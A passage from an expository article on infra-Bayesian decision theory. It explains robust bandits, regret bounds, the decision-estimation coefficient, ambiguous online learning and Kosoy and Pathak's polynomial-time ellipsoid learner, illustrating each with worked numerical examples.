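m E_μ[reward] + (1 − m),

which is an a-measure with scale m and constant 1 − m. A contradiction counts as the highest ordinary reward, and that is enough for Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging.

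With the noisy transparent boxes, the smaller reward is enough only if the game goes on for long enough. Suppose the box is full 1% of the time when the predictor expects two-boxing, and the agent's policy is to two-box if the box is empty and one-box if it is full. The most the agent can earn in a round is 11, so a contradiction is worth 11. In a single round, a correct prediction gives the agent 10, but a wrong one gives it only

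0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.10.

Nature therefore predicts wrongly, and this policy guarantees no more than always two-boxing.

In a game of n rounds, a contradiction removes the whole history, so the agent's reward counts as 11 in every round. One wrong prediction then lowers the agent's reward by 9 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 it raises the reward in all n rounds from 10 to 11. The expected gain of 0.01n makes up for the expected loss of 8.91 when n is at least 891, so in games that long, nature can't reduce the agent's expected total by predicting wrongly, even once. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* states a general theorem of this kind: if a problem satisfies pseudocausality, the best loss the agent can guarantee converges to the best loss possible against the real predictor as later rounds matter almost as much as earlier ones.

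## Can an agent learn the game when it does not know nature's options?

So far the agent has mostly known the limits on nature's choices, such as the range of 0.28 to 0.70 for the chance of heads in Troffaes's six-gamble example. In practice, it usually has to infer these limits from what it observes. Kosoy's robust bandit is a simple setting for studying whether it can. In learning theory, a bandit is a repeated choice among actions whose rewards the agent doesn't know at the start. In a robust bandit, the agent doesn't know which credal set over outcomes belongs to each action.

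### The game, round by round

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, set out the game as follows. The agent has a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every action. Nature picks one of them at the start, which is then the true hypothesis, and doesn't reveal it. Each of the T rounds has four steps:

1. The agent picks an action.
2. Nature picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action.
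3. Chance draws an outcome from this distribution, and the agent sees the outcome.
4. The agent receives a reward that depends, in a way it knows, on the action and the outcome.

Nature can take the whole history into account and pick a different distribution every time. The agent never sees the distribution itself.

Let v(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a under the true hypothesis, and let V be the highest of these numbers. V is the value of the true game for a single round, and the agent's regret is

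T·V − E[total reward over the T rounds].

The benchmark is therefore what an agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets but not nature's choices within them. An agent learns the game if, whichever hypothesis is true and however nature plays, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

### Two hypotheses and two actions

Suppose every reward is 1 or 0, and the agent knows that action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3. It has two hypotheses about the probability that action 1 gives a reward of 1. Under High, this probability is always between 0.4 and 0.8. Under Low, it is always between 0.1 and 0.5. The value of the game is 0.4 under High, where action 1 is best, and 0.3 under Low, where action 2 is best.

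Now suppose Low is true and nature holds the chance for action 1 at 0.45. This is in both ranges, so the agent can't learn from any amount of data which hypothesis nature picked. But if the agent plays action 1 for 10,000 rounds, it earns about 4,500, while the benchmark under Low is 3,000. Its regret is about −1,500, so not knowing the hypothesis doesn't hurt it. To hurt the agent, nature would have to lower the chance below 0.3, which is outside High's range, and the agent could then discover that High was wrong. Kosoy and Pathak make a similar point about their own learner, which may never discover all the constraints on nature but doesn't need to learn about possibilities that nature never uses.

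A simple rule is enough to learn this game. The agent plays action 1 as long as its total reward after n rounds is at least

0.4n − √(n ln T),

and if the total ever falls below this line, it switches to action 2 for good. Under High, the total should be at least 0.4n on average. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random quantities (the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality), the probability of being below the line after any given round is at most 1/T², so the probability of ever falling below it is at most 1/T. A mistaken switch costs 0.1 per round, which adds at most 0.1 to the expected regret.

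Under Low, the agent's shortfall against 0.3 per round while it is still on or above the line is at most

0.3n − (0.4n − √(n ln T)) = √(n ln T) − 0.1n,

which is never more than 2.5 ln T. That is about 23 for 10,000 rounds and 35 for a million. Once the agent has switched, its expected shortfall stops growing. Nature does the most damage by holding the chance near 0.2 for roughly the first 230 of 10,000 rounds.

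Nature could also try to lull the agent by holding the chance at 0.45 for 5,000 rounds and then dropping it to 0.1. Because of its early winnings, the agent would take about another 1,660 rounds to switch, losing about 330 against the benchmark. But it would have been 750 ahead of the benchmark before the drop. An agent that also tracked recent rounds separately would notice the drop sooner, but it doesn't need to do this to keep its regret low.

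### What the weaker benchmark gives up

In a stochastic bandit, each action has a fixed distribution of rewards, and the benchmark over T rounds is T times the expected reward of the best action. In an adversarial bandit, nature can change the rewards from round to round. The usual benchmark is then the total reward of the best fixed action in hindsight, meaning what that action would have earned if the agent had taken it every round and nature's choices had stayed the same.

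To compare the benchmarks, suppose the agent knows that action 1 yields 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that action 2 always yields 0.5. The table shows the value of each benchmark per round.

| Nature's chance for action 1 | Best action in a stochastic bandit | Best fixed action in hindsight | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 in turn | Not defined | 0.6 | 0.5 |
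| Always 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The value of the game can't be higher than the hindsight benchmark, because an action's expected reward in any round is at least its lowest expectation. The value can be much lower, though. If nature always sets the chance to 0.8, an agent that plays action 2 for 10,000 rounds has no regret against the value of the game, although action 1 would have earned it 3,000 more. The agent gives up any guarantee that it will benefit when nature doesn't choose the worst case for it.

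How much the agent gives up depends on its hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and that an agent with low regret under all its hypotheses must do about as well as the most favourable true one allows. Suppose the agent above also had the hypothesis that action 1 pays with probability exactly 0.8. This hypothesis would be true in the last row of the table, and its value is 0.8, so an agent with low regret under it would have to earn nearly 0.8 per round. In the game with High and Low, both hypotheses are true if nature always plays 0.45, so the agent should earn at least about 0.4.

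When there are few actions, algorithms for adversarial bandits keep the agent's regret against the best fixed action in hindsight to the order of √(AT) for A actions and T rounds. Its regret against the value of the game is no larger. When there are very many actions, these algorithms need the reward to vary regularly with the action, for example linearly. Kosoy requires only that the credal set vary regularly with the action. Within that set, nature can still respond to a tiny change in the action with a large change in the outcome.

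The hindsight benchmark also becomes too demanding when each round has many steps. Suppose a round consists of 20 choices between left and right, and nature can decide which sequences lead to a reward. If nature secretly picks one sequence and rewards only that one in every round, the best fixed plan in hindsight always collects the reward. But there are more than a million sequences, and the agent may have to try a large share of them to find the right one. The value of this game is zero, since nature could have rewarded nothing, so the agent has no regret relative to that value. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem showing that in robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best fixed plan can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

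### Setting traffic lights

Kosoy's main example is an algorithm that sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. Traffic depends on events around the city, and perhaps on driving habits influenced by earlier settings, so it has no fixed distribution. A small change in timing might also have a large effect, which rules out the usual methods for adversarial bandits.

In a simplified version, two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with a traffic light at each crossing. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema are both constant, but the algorithm doesn't know either number. Nature decides how the beach and cinema trips are split between the two destinations, and can take the lights into account.

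If a light is red for r seconds and green for g, a driver has a probability of r/(r + g) of meeting a red light and then waits r/2 seconds on average. The average wait is therefore

r² / (2(r + g)).

The reward is minus the total waiting time. Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 400 trips on the third road each day, and each light has a 60-second cycle. If the lights give beach traffic 20 seconds of red and cinema traffic 40, the total wait is about 144 minutes when everyone goes to the beach and 244 minutes when everyone goes to the cinema. If all the lights are red for 30 seconds, the total is 175 minutes wherever people go.

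The best guarantee is about 171 minutes, with 34 seconds of red for leisure traffic at both crossings. With 900 leisure trips and 300 on the third road, the best red time would be 24 seconds. The algorithm therefore needs to learn the two constants, which it can do by counting trips and averaging over many days. It doesn't need to predict how the leisure trips will divide, which may never follow a pattern.

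### Why rewards alone are not enough

If the algorithm received only the total waiting time, it could not determine whether a bad day was due to heavy traffic on the third road or to leisure drivers taking the slower route. This is one reason the agent in a robust bandit sees outcomes as well as rewards.

There is also a mathematical reason. In the version Kosoy analyses, each hypothesis describes an action's credal set with linear equations for the expected outcome, such as "the expected number of leisure trips is 600". If the only outcome is the reward, an equation either fixes the expected reward, as in a stochastic bandit, or doesn't restrict it. Any other description has to use inequalities, such as "action 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.4".

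Inequalities can make learning very slow. For example, there might be 1,000 actions and 1,000 hypotheses, where each hypothesis gives a different action at least a 0.6 chance of reward and leaves the other actions unconstrained. Nature can make all the other actions yield no reward, so the agent has to search for the good one, and each failure rules out only one hypothesis. High and Low are also inequalities, but they were easy to learn about because only one action was uncertain.

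Kosoy proves a lower bound for a similar problem in which the actions are the points on a sphere in D dimensions. For a family of hypotheses that comes ever closer to inequalities as T grows, the regret is at least of the order of

T^((D−3)/(D−1)).

With 11 dimensions, this is T^0.8, and with 21 it is T^0.9. So the regret can grow almost in proportion to T, even though D numbers are enough to specify a hypothesis. Equations help because the agent learns about a combination of the unknown parameters when the average outcome conflicts with what it expected, and the number of independent combinations is limited. In some cases, an agent that sees only its reward can avoid the problem by treating the square, cube and higher powers of the reward as additional outcomes. The equations can then relate the average reward to the reward's variability.

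### How fast can the agent learn?

For hypotheses that consist of linear equations, Kosoy, whose thesis of 2024 became an article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, gives an algorithm with regret of order √T against the value of the game. With more detail, and leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T, the bound is proportional to

(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T.

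Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of independent equations for each action. The number of actions does not appear in the bound, so the bound also covers cases with infinitely many actions, such as the possible timings of a traffic light. If T grows from 10,000 to a million, √T grows from 100 to 1,000, and the bound on regret per round falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

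No algorithm can improve on √T regret in general. If the expected rewards of two actions differ by about 1/√T, the agent needs about T rounds to tell them apart, and choosing the worse one for that long loses about √T in expected reward. Stochastic bandits with linear rewards are a special case of Kosoy's setting, and the known lower bound on their regret is proportional to Z√T.

The number S measures the angle at which a hypothesis's equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and an equation restricts them to a line. If the line passes through the centre, moving it sideways by 0.01 barely changes where it meets the edge. If the line only touches the edge, moving it inwards by 0.01 turns a single point into a segment that extends 0.14 in each direction. So when S is close to zero, a small error about the equation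 becomes a large error about nature's worst choice.

R is large if an action's credal set is much more sensitive to some of the unknown parameters than to others. Kosoy shows that a bound of this kind must depend on both R and S. In one family of problems with only two parameters, where R can be as large as about T^(3/2), every agent's expected regret is proportional to T. Knowing that a bound is of order √T is therefore useless without knowing how large R is. Kosoy leaves open whether W is necessary.

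If the hypotheses are far enough apart, the regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Suppose one hypothesis is true and another is at least as optimistic about the reward that the agent can guarantee. If the optimistic hypothesis's best action is not optimal under the true one, the agent might play it by mistake. Kosoy defines the gap as the smallest distance, over all such pairs, between the credal sets that the two hypotheses assign to this action. If the gap is positive, nature can't make the action's outcomes fit both hypotheses, so the agent can discover its mistake.

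A positive gap is sufficient for logarithmic regret but not necessary. High and Low have no gap, because their ranges for action 1 overlap between 0.4 and 0.5, yet the simple switching rule had a regret of at most about 2.5 ln T. Nature could keep the agent from telling High from Low only by choosing a chance in the overlap, where the agent earned more than the benchmark of 0.3.

Kosoy's result also covers repeated zero-sum games in which the agent sees its opponent's moves but doesn't know the payoffs. Regret in these games can therefore also be logarithmic when the gap is positive, whereas earlier bounds were of order √T. The improvement may only matter in extremely long games, because the bound contains a factor of (mn)^(17/3), where m and n are the numbers of strategies on the two sides. With three strategies on each side, this factor is about 255,000. It may be so large more because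 of the method of proof than because of the difficulty of the games.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Kosoy's bounds depend on linear equations. Appel and Kosoy ask more generally which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn from. One of their examples is a household robot that can describe the movement of objects with fixed probabilities but the behaviour of people only with a set of distributions.

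Their answer extends a theory that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for precise hypotheses. At each round, the agent has a forecast of the outcome of every action. It wants to choose an action that earns a high reward or, failing that, one that will show it if the forecast is wrong. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well the agent can do by this standard in the worst case. One version is

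min_p max_M ( V_M − E_{a∼p}[f(a)] − γ E_{a∼p}[d(a, M)] ).

Here p is the agent's lottery over actions, M is a hypothesis, V_M is the value of the game under M, and f(a) is the reward that the agent forecasts for action a. The term d(a, M) is the squared Hellinger distance between the forecast for a and the credal set that M assigns to a. Hellinger distance reflects how easily data can distinguish two distributions. If the forecast lies inside the credal set, d is zero, because nature could have produced outcomes that match it. The number γ sets how much regret the agent will accept in exchange for information.

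High and Low show how this leads the agent to experiment. Suppose it forecasts that action 1 pays with chance 0.2 and action 2 with chance 0.3. The forecast for action 1 fits Low but not High, and its squared distance from High's nearest value, 0.4, is about 0.0243. If the agent plays action 1 with probability q, the expression in brackets is 0.1q under Low and

0.1 + 0.1q − 0.0243γq

under High. With γ = 100, these are equal at q = 0.041, and the coefficient is 0.0041. The agent should therefore try action 1 about 4% of the time, although it forecasts a lower reward for it. If its forecast for action 1 were 0.45, it could play that action every time, and the bracket would be negative under both hypotheses.

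Appel and Kosoy mostly use a related version of the coefficient that replaces γ with a number ε. Roughly, ε² is the largest average difference between the forecast and a hypothesis at which the hypothesis still counts in full. They prove that the agent's regret against the value of the game is at most 2T times the coefficient's largest value over all possible forecasts, plus terms for forecasting errors. With a good forecasting method, ε is about 1/√T, so if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

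When hypotheses are credal sets, a forecast can be accurate and still far too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis says that an action earns at least 0.7, nature always makes it earn 0.8, and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast never conflicts with the hypothesis, but the agent keeps expecting more than it gets. Appel and Kosoy therefore have to bound the agent's total overestimate separately, which isn't necessary with precise hypotheses because a forecast that is accurate enough can't be far too optimistic.

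Here, a problem is called learnable if some algorithm's worst-case regret over T rounds is at most a constant times T^p, for some p below 1. This power-law learnability is stricter than requiring the regret per round to go to zero. A regret of T/ln T, for example, meets the weaker requirement but is not bounded by a constant times T^p for any p below 1. With that regret, the agent needs about 10^43 rounds to bring its regret per round down to 0.01, compared with about 10^20 for a regret of T^0.9.

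The problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the forecasting errors grow more slowly than a power of T with an exponent below 1. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. Between these cases, the theory leaves some uncertainty about how fast the agent can learn. The table ignores forecasting errors and logarithmic factors.

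| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The upper and lower bounds differ because their proofs use different values of ε. When the coefficient shrinks like ε^(1/2), the upper bound uses ε of about T^(−1/2), which gives T × T^(−1/4) = T^(3/4). The lower bound holds only for ε of about 1/T, which gives T × T^(−1/2) = T^(1/2). For precise hypotheses, the two bounds are much closer together.

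Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two problems. For robust bandits with linear equations, they reduce the dependence on the number of parameters from Z² to Z, as in the best bounds for ordinary linear bandits. The other problem is to learn a robust Markov decision process with finitely many states over repeated episodes. The agent's "action" is then its policy for a whole episode, and the outcome is everything it observes until the episode ends. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, they obtain a regret after T episodes of order

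H √(S³ A T),

again without logarithmic factors. In 2021, Tian and colleagues had obtained H² (S A T²)^(1/3), which grows faster with T. One of their two factors of H comes from allowing larger total rewards. Leaving that factor and all constants aside, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A. For 10 states and 5 actions, this is 50 million episodes. These results concern only how much data the agent needs, and the algorithm behind them may need an impractical amount of computation.

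### Predicting which outcomes are possible

In a robust bandit, the agent can ignore constraints on nature that don't affect its reward. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a related problem, without probabilities or rewards, in which the agent has to predict what nature can do. In each round, the agent sees a situation and predicts a set of labels, and nature then reveals one label. The true hypothesis assigns a set of permitted labels to every situation, and nature must choose from that set. For example, physics limits where a car can be a moment from now, and the driver chooses among those positions.

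A prediction α is correct if the revealed label y is in α and every label in α is permitted:

y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

If the label y is outside the prediction α, the agent was overconfident. If α includes a label that h excludes, the agent was underconfident and may never find out. The prediction need not contain every label that h permits, because nature can avoid using some of them, and the agent would then have no way to discover them.

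Suppose there are 1,000 situations, and both 0 and 1 are possible labels in all but one, where the label must be 1. The agent doesn't know which situation is the exception. It can start by predicting only 1 in every situation, then predict both labels in a situation once it has seen a 0 there. This strategy makes at most 999 mistakes, one for each situation where 0 is possible, and Kosoy shows that nature can force that many. If the agent instead had 1,000 hypotheses that each gave one definite label per situation, it could always predict the label given by most of the surviving hypotheses. It would then make at most nine mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of them.

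With infinitely many situations, the agent can instead start by predicting both labels. If a situation has come up √T times in T rounds and the label was always 1, the agent predicts only 1 there until it sees a 0. It makes at most √T underconfident mistakes in the exceptional situation. At most √T situations can come up that often, and each leads to at most one overconfident mistake, so the agent makes at most √T of those too. Over 10,000 rounds, that is no more than 200 mistakes.

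In general, the number of mistakes nature can force is either bounded, of order √T, or proportional to T, up to logarithmic factors. The version of the paper published the following year (Kosoy 2026) relates these cases to the Littlestone dimension, a classical measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force, and a new "ambiguous" counterpart. If both dimensions are finite, the number of mistakes is bounded. If only the ambiguous dimension is infinite, as with infinitely many situations in the example, the number is of order √T. If both are infinite, it is proportional to T. The √T case does not occur in ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis permits only one label.

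### Does learnability single out maximin?

Kosoy has also asked whether learnability could justify the maximin rule itself in environments with states, where the agent gives increasing weight to the distant future. A decision rule here is any continuous way of assigning a value to the credal set of histories that a policy leads to. The rule is learnable for a set of hypotheses if an agent that doesn't know which one is true can come arbitrarily close to the value it could have achieved if it had known. Maximin is learnable for a broad class of finite environments in which no move permanently cuts the agent off from any state.

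Some natural alternatives fail. Suppose a farmer values a plan by its lowest expected wheat crop plus its lowest expected barley crop, taking each minimum separately. Each year, the farmer chooses between two ways of planting before learning whether it will be wet or dry.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Planting A | 0.5 wheat, 0.5 barley | 0.5 wheat, 0.5 barley |
| Planting B | 1.0 wheat, 0.2 barley | 0.5 wheat, 0.5 barley |

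If every year must be wet, A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 1.2. If nature can choose the weather, A is still worth 1.0, but B is worth only 0.7, the sum of its lowest wheat crop (0.5) and its lowest barley crop (0.2). So B is the better choice in the first case and A in the second. If every year so far has been wet, the farmer can't tell which case holds, no matter how many years have passed.

A farmer who maximises the lowest expected total crop doesn't have this problem. B guarantees 1.0, the same as A, if nature can choose the weather, and 1.2 if every year is wet. The farmer can therefore plant B without knowing which hypothesis is true, much as the agent could keep playing action 1 when nature held its chance at 0.45.

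Kosoy reports that the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expectations, is learnable under the same conditions as maximin. Any rule that never assigns a lower value to a larger credal set, such as maximax, also seems to be learnable. Kosoy considers these rules uninteresting because the agent can in effect assume that nature is on its side. It is not known whether any other continuous rule is learnable. Finding one could lead to generalisations of infra-Bayesianism, while Kosoy thinks that if there are none, this would be a new kind of justification for maximin.

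That justification would still be incomplete, because it wouldn't exclude the Hurwicz rule. In the six-gamble example, the Hurwicz rule chooses gamble 2, 3 or 5 depending on the weight it gives to the worst case, and learnability doesn't determine this weight. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom would exclude every weight except the one that gives maximin, but an argument that relied on it would no longer be independent of their axioms.

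## How does such a learner work, and how much computation does it need?

Regret bounds show how much data an agent needs, but an algorithm that meets them may take too long to run. Kosoy left open the question of when her algorithm for robust bandits, or any other low-regret algorithm, could run efficiently. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak answered this for one class of problems. Their algorithm has regret of order √T against the value of the game, where T is the number of rounds. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of T and the length of the problem's description. They also showed that several small extensions of this class have no such algorithm, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false.

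### Balls and chords

In their setting, actions and outcomes are vectors, each confined to a ball. The reward for action x and outcome y is a·x + b·y, with coefficients a and b that the agent knows. A hypothesis restricts the mean outcome with linear equations,

C y + B x + d = 0,

and nature may pick any distribution whose mean satisfies them. The agent doesn't know C, B or d. This is narrower than Kosoy's original theory. It leaves out her traffic lights, for instance, because the total waiting time multiplies the number of trips by a quantity that depends on the timing.

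A small case shows the geometry. Let the action x be a number between −1 and 1, let the outcome (y₁, y₂) lie in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be y₂. Suppose the true hypothesis is y₁ = 0.3 + 0.3x. Each action then picks out a vertical chord of the disc, and nature does the most damage at the bottom of the chord, so the action's lowest expected reward is

v(x) = −√(1 − (0.3 + 0.3x)²).

This is −1 at x = −1 and −0.8 at x = 1, so the value of the game is −0.8 and the best action is x = 1. The agent doesn't know this at the start, because the equation might have been y₁ = 0.3 − 0.3x, which would make x = −1 best.

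Kosoy and Pathak also require that no such line comes close to only touching the edge of the disc, which is what the number S measured in Kosoy's regret bound. Let K(x) be the part of the outcome ball D that satisfies the equations for action x. Any point p that satisfies them but lies outside D must obey

distance(p, D) ≥ S · distance(p, K(x))

for some fixed S above 0. In the disc, S can be as large as half the length of the shortest chord, which is 0.8 here. If the agent thinks the best action's chord is at y₁ = 0.59 instead of 0.6, it puts the worst reward at −0.807 instead of −0.8.

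### An ellipsoid of feasible outcomes

The agent joins each action and outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The equations confine the vectors for mean outcomes to a flat subspace, which has three dimensions in the disc example. If the agent could see the means themselves, it could record each new direction as it came up and would have the whole subspace after at most three. But it sees random outcomes, and an average of n of them is typically off by about 1/√n, so it can't be certain of any direction. It therefore keeps an ellipsoid, the set of all w with

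wᵀ Q⁻¹ w ≤ 1,

for a matrix Q that it updates. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 1/√n, which is too small to contain any vector whose first coordinate is 1. At first, then, the agent treats no outcome as feasible.

The first of Kosoy and Pathak's two algorithms divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds. In each block, the agent does the following:

1. It treats an outcome y as feasible for action x if y is in the outcome ball and (1, x, y) is in the ellipsoid.
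2. If some action has no feasible outcome, it chooses that action. Otherwise, it chooses the action whose lowest feasible reward is highest.
3. It plays this action for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
4. If the vector w̄ for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, it replaces Q with Q + w̄w̄ᵀ, which stretches the ellipsoid far enough to include w̄.

The table shows the disc example in blocks of 10,000 rounds, when nature starts out generous. In the first four blocks, all of nature's choices are on the edge of the disc, where a mean is possible only if every outcome is the same, so the averages contain no noise. The expected rewards are approximate.

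| Block | Action | Lowest reward the agent expects | Nature's mean outcome | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No feasible outcome | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | No feasible outcome | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 |
| 5 onwards | 1 | −0.8 | Anywhere on the chord | −0.8 or more |

The agent is optimistic about which options nature has, but it expects nature to choose the worst of them for the agent. Before block 3, it had seen nature do only one thing at x = −1, so it assumed nature could do nothing else there and expected a reward of 1. Nature then used a worse option, and from then on the agent expected that option whenever it considered x = −1. If the agent had also been pessimistic about the options, and had assumed from the start that nature could choose any point in the disc, every action would have looked equally bad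 and it would have had no reason to prefer x = 1.

The optimism is safe because the agent earns at least what it expected as long as nature stays within the feasible outcomes. If nature doesn't, the average falls outside the ellipsoid and the agent learns something.

### Choosing the length of a block

A block is informative if it makes the agent enlarge the ellipsoid. The agent can lose an amount proportional to n in such a block, since nothing limits how bad the outcomes are. But the number of informative blocks is at most proportional to log n. The update multiplies the determinant of Q by 1 + w̄ᵀQ⁻¹w̄, which is more than 2 whenever w̄ is outside the ellipsoid. Each informative block therefore more than doubles the determinant, which increases the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of more than √2. The ellipsoid can't keep growing at this rate because the vectors w have bounded length.

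In any other block, the average reward is at least the lowest reward that the agent thought feasible for its action. This is also at least what it expected from the truly best action, because it chose the action with the highest such reward. The ellipsoid extends only about 1/√n beyond the true subspace, so every outcome that the agent wrongly thinks feasible is close to one that really is. With the condition on S, the agent's expectation for the best action is then at most about 1/√n below the value of the game. A block of n rounds therefore costs at most about n/√n = √n, and there are at most T/n of these blocks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret is at most

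n + T/√n.

| Block length n, with T = 1,000,000 | Informative blocks | Other blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The two terms are equal when n = T^(2/3), and the regret is then of order T^(2/3).

### Ending a block early

The first algorithm wastes rounds. In block 3 of the disc example, the very first outcome was far outside the ellipsoid, but the agent played x = −1 for another 9,999 rounds. To stop sooner, it needs to know how much an outcome outside the ellipsoid might be costing it. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm therefore drops the rule that an outcome is either feasible or not, and scores each action by

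min_y [ r(x, y) + λ p(x, y) ],

where r is the reward, p(x, y) is wᵀQ⁻¹w for w = (1, x, y), and y ranges over the whole outcome ball. In the agent's calculation, nature may now pick any outcome, but the agent gets a bonus of λp, which is large if the outcome is unlike anything it has seen. This discourages nature from picking such outcomes, much as the infinite reward in the Nirvana trick discouraged it from predicting wrongly.

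With high probability, an outcome's reward falls short of the action's true worst case by at most c√p, where c depends on the dimensions and on S but only logarithmically on T. For any positive λ,

c√p ≤ λp + c²/(4λ),

because the difference between the two sides is a square. Every action's score is therefore at most c²/(4λ) below its true worst case. The agent plays the action with the highest score, so after n rounds of a block with average outcome ȳ, its regret for the block is at most

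λ n p(x, ȳ) + n c²/(4λ).

The agent can calculate n p(x, ȳ) after every round, and it ends the block as soon as this value reaches 1. The block lasts two rounds if p stays near 0.5 and a thousand if p stays near 0.001. This algorithm starts with Q equal to the identity matrix, so an outcome of (0.6, 0.8) at x = 1 has p = 1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 3, and the first block of the disc example would end after one round.

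When a block ends, the agent adds n w̄w̄ᵀ to Q, which gives more weight to longer blocks because their averages are more accurate. This at least doubles the determinant of Q, so the number of blocks is again at most logarithmic. Each block adds about λ to the regret and each round adds about 1/λ, so the total is roughly λ + T/λ. With λ = √T, the regret is of order √T, an improvement on T^(2/3) that Kosoy and Pathak credit to GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms in the regret.

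Those constants are large. With rewards between −1 and 1, no agent's regret can exceed 2T, and Kosoy and Pathak's bound for the disc example is weaker than that limit until T passes about 200 billion. Much of the constants' size may come from the method of proof. The bound also grows with (1 + 1/S)², which is 121 if S is 0.1 and 441 if S is 0.05, although the agent doesn't need to know S to run the algorithm.

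### One maximisation instead of two players

In both algorithms, the agent must find the best of infinitely many actions, and scoring each action means finding the reply by nature that is worst for the agent. Checking a grid of actions is infeasible in high dimensions, since ten values for each of 20 coordinates already make 10²⁰ actions. Duality avoids this search by turning nature's minimisation into a maximisation, which the agent can solve together with its own.

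Take x = 1 in the disc example, where nature minimises y₂ subject to y₁ = 0.6. Suppose that nature may break this equation but has to pay for it at a price z, which can be positive or negative. It then minimises

y₂ + z(y₁ − 0.6)

over the whole disc, and the lowest value it can reach is −√(1 + z²) − 0.6z. This is never above −0.8, because nature can still obey the equation and pay nothing. At z = 0 it is −1, and at z = −0.75 it is −1.25 + 0.45 = −0.8. The right price thus leaves nature nothing to gain from breaking the equation. A version of the minimax theorem guarantees that prices can always close the gap in this way, or come arbitrarily close.

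The agent can therefore choose x and z together to maximise

−√(1 + z²) − (0.3 + 0.3x)z,

and nature has disappeared from the problem. The same step works when the agent has only an ellipsoid instead of the true equation. In the first algorithm, nature's outcome must lie in both the ball and the ellipsoid, and each adds a square root like the one above. In the second, the bonus adds a quadratic term instead.

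The remaining problem is still not easy, because it contains the product of x and z and can have several peaks. For example, if the equation were y₁ = 0.1 + 0.5x, the worst-case reward would be about −0.92 at x = −1, fall to −1 at x = −0.2, and rise to −0.8 at x = 1. An agent that started at x = −1 and made only small improvements would stay there and miss the higher reward at x = 1.

Kosoy and Pathak solve the second algorithm's optimisation problem with a theorem from Bienstock's *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (2014). The theorem covers optimising a quadratic function under a fixed number of quadratic constraints, at least one of which defines an ellipsoid. Given a subroutine that existing methods provide, an algorithm can come within ε of the best value in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in log(1/ε). Replacing the square root with an extra variable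 turns the second algorithm's problem into one with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. An approximate solution is good enough because an error of 1/T in each score adds at most 1 to the total regret. The agent also solves the problem only once per block, and there are few blocks.

### Four extensions that are hard

Bienstock notes that adding an arbitrary collection of linear constraints to such a problem can make it NP-hard, which suggests that the balls matter, and Kosoy and Pathak confirm this. They count a learner as efficient if it runs in polynomial time and its regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above 0. If they required only that average regret vanish, a slow learner could qualify by postponing its calculations until the time they took was short relative to the number of rounds.

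For three extensions, even planning, which means finding a nearly best action when the agent knows the true hypothesis, has been shown to be hard. Learning is therefore hard too, because a planner could use an efficient learner to find such an action. The planner would simulate the learner against the known hypothesis, with nature always giving the worst permitted outcome, and then take the learner's action from a random round. If the learner's average regret is small enough, that action is probably close to the best.

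| Change to the setting | Problem it can encode | What is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes lie in a simplex | Maximum cut | Planning and learning |
| Actions lie in a general polytope | Maximum cut | Planning and learning |
| The equations may multiply actions by outcomes | Clique | Planning and learning |
| Actions and hypotheses are sets of points in a network | Clique | Learning only |

The maximum cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. To encode it with a polytope, let the action assign each point i a number x_i between −1 and 1, so that the actions form a cube. For each link, the hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the outcome at γ(x_i − x_j), where γ is a small constant. The reward is one further coordinate. As with the chords of the disc, nature can push it down to

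−√(1 − γ² Σ(x_i − x_j)²),

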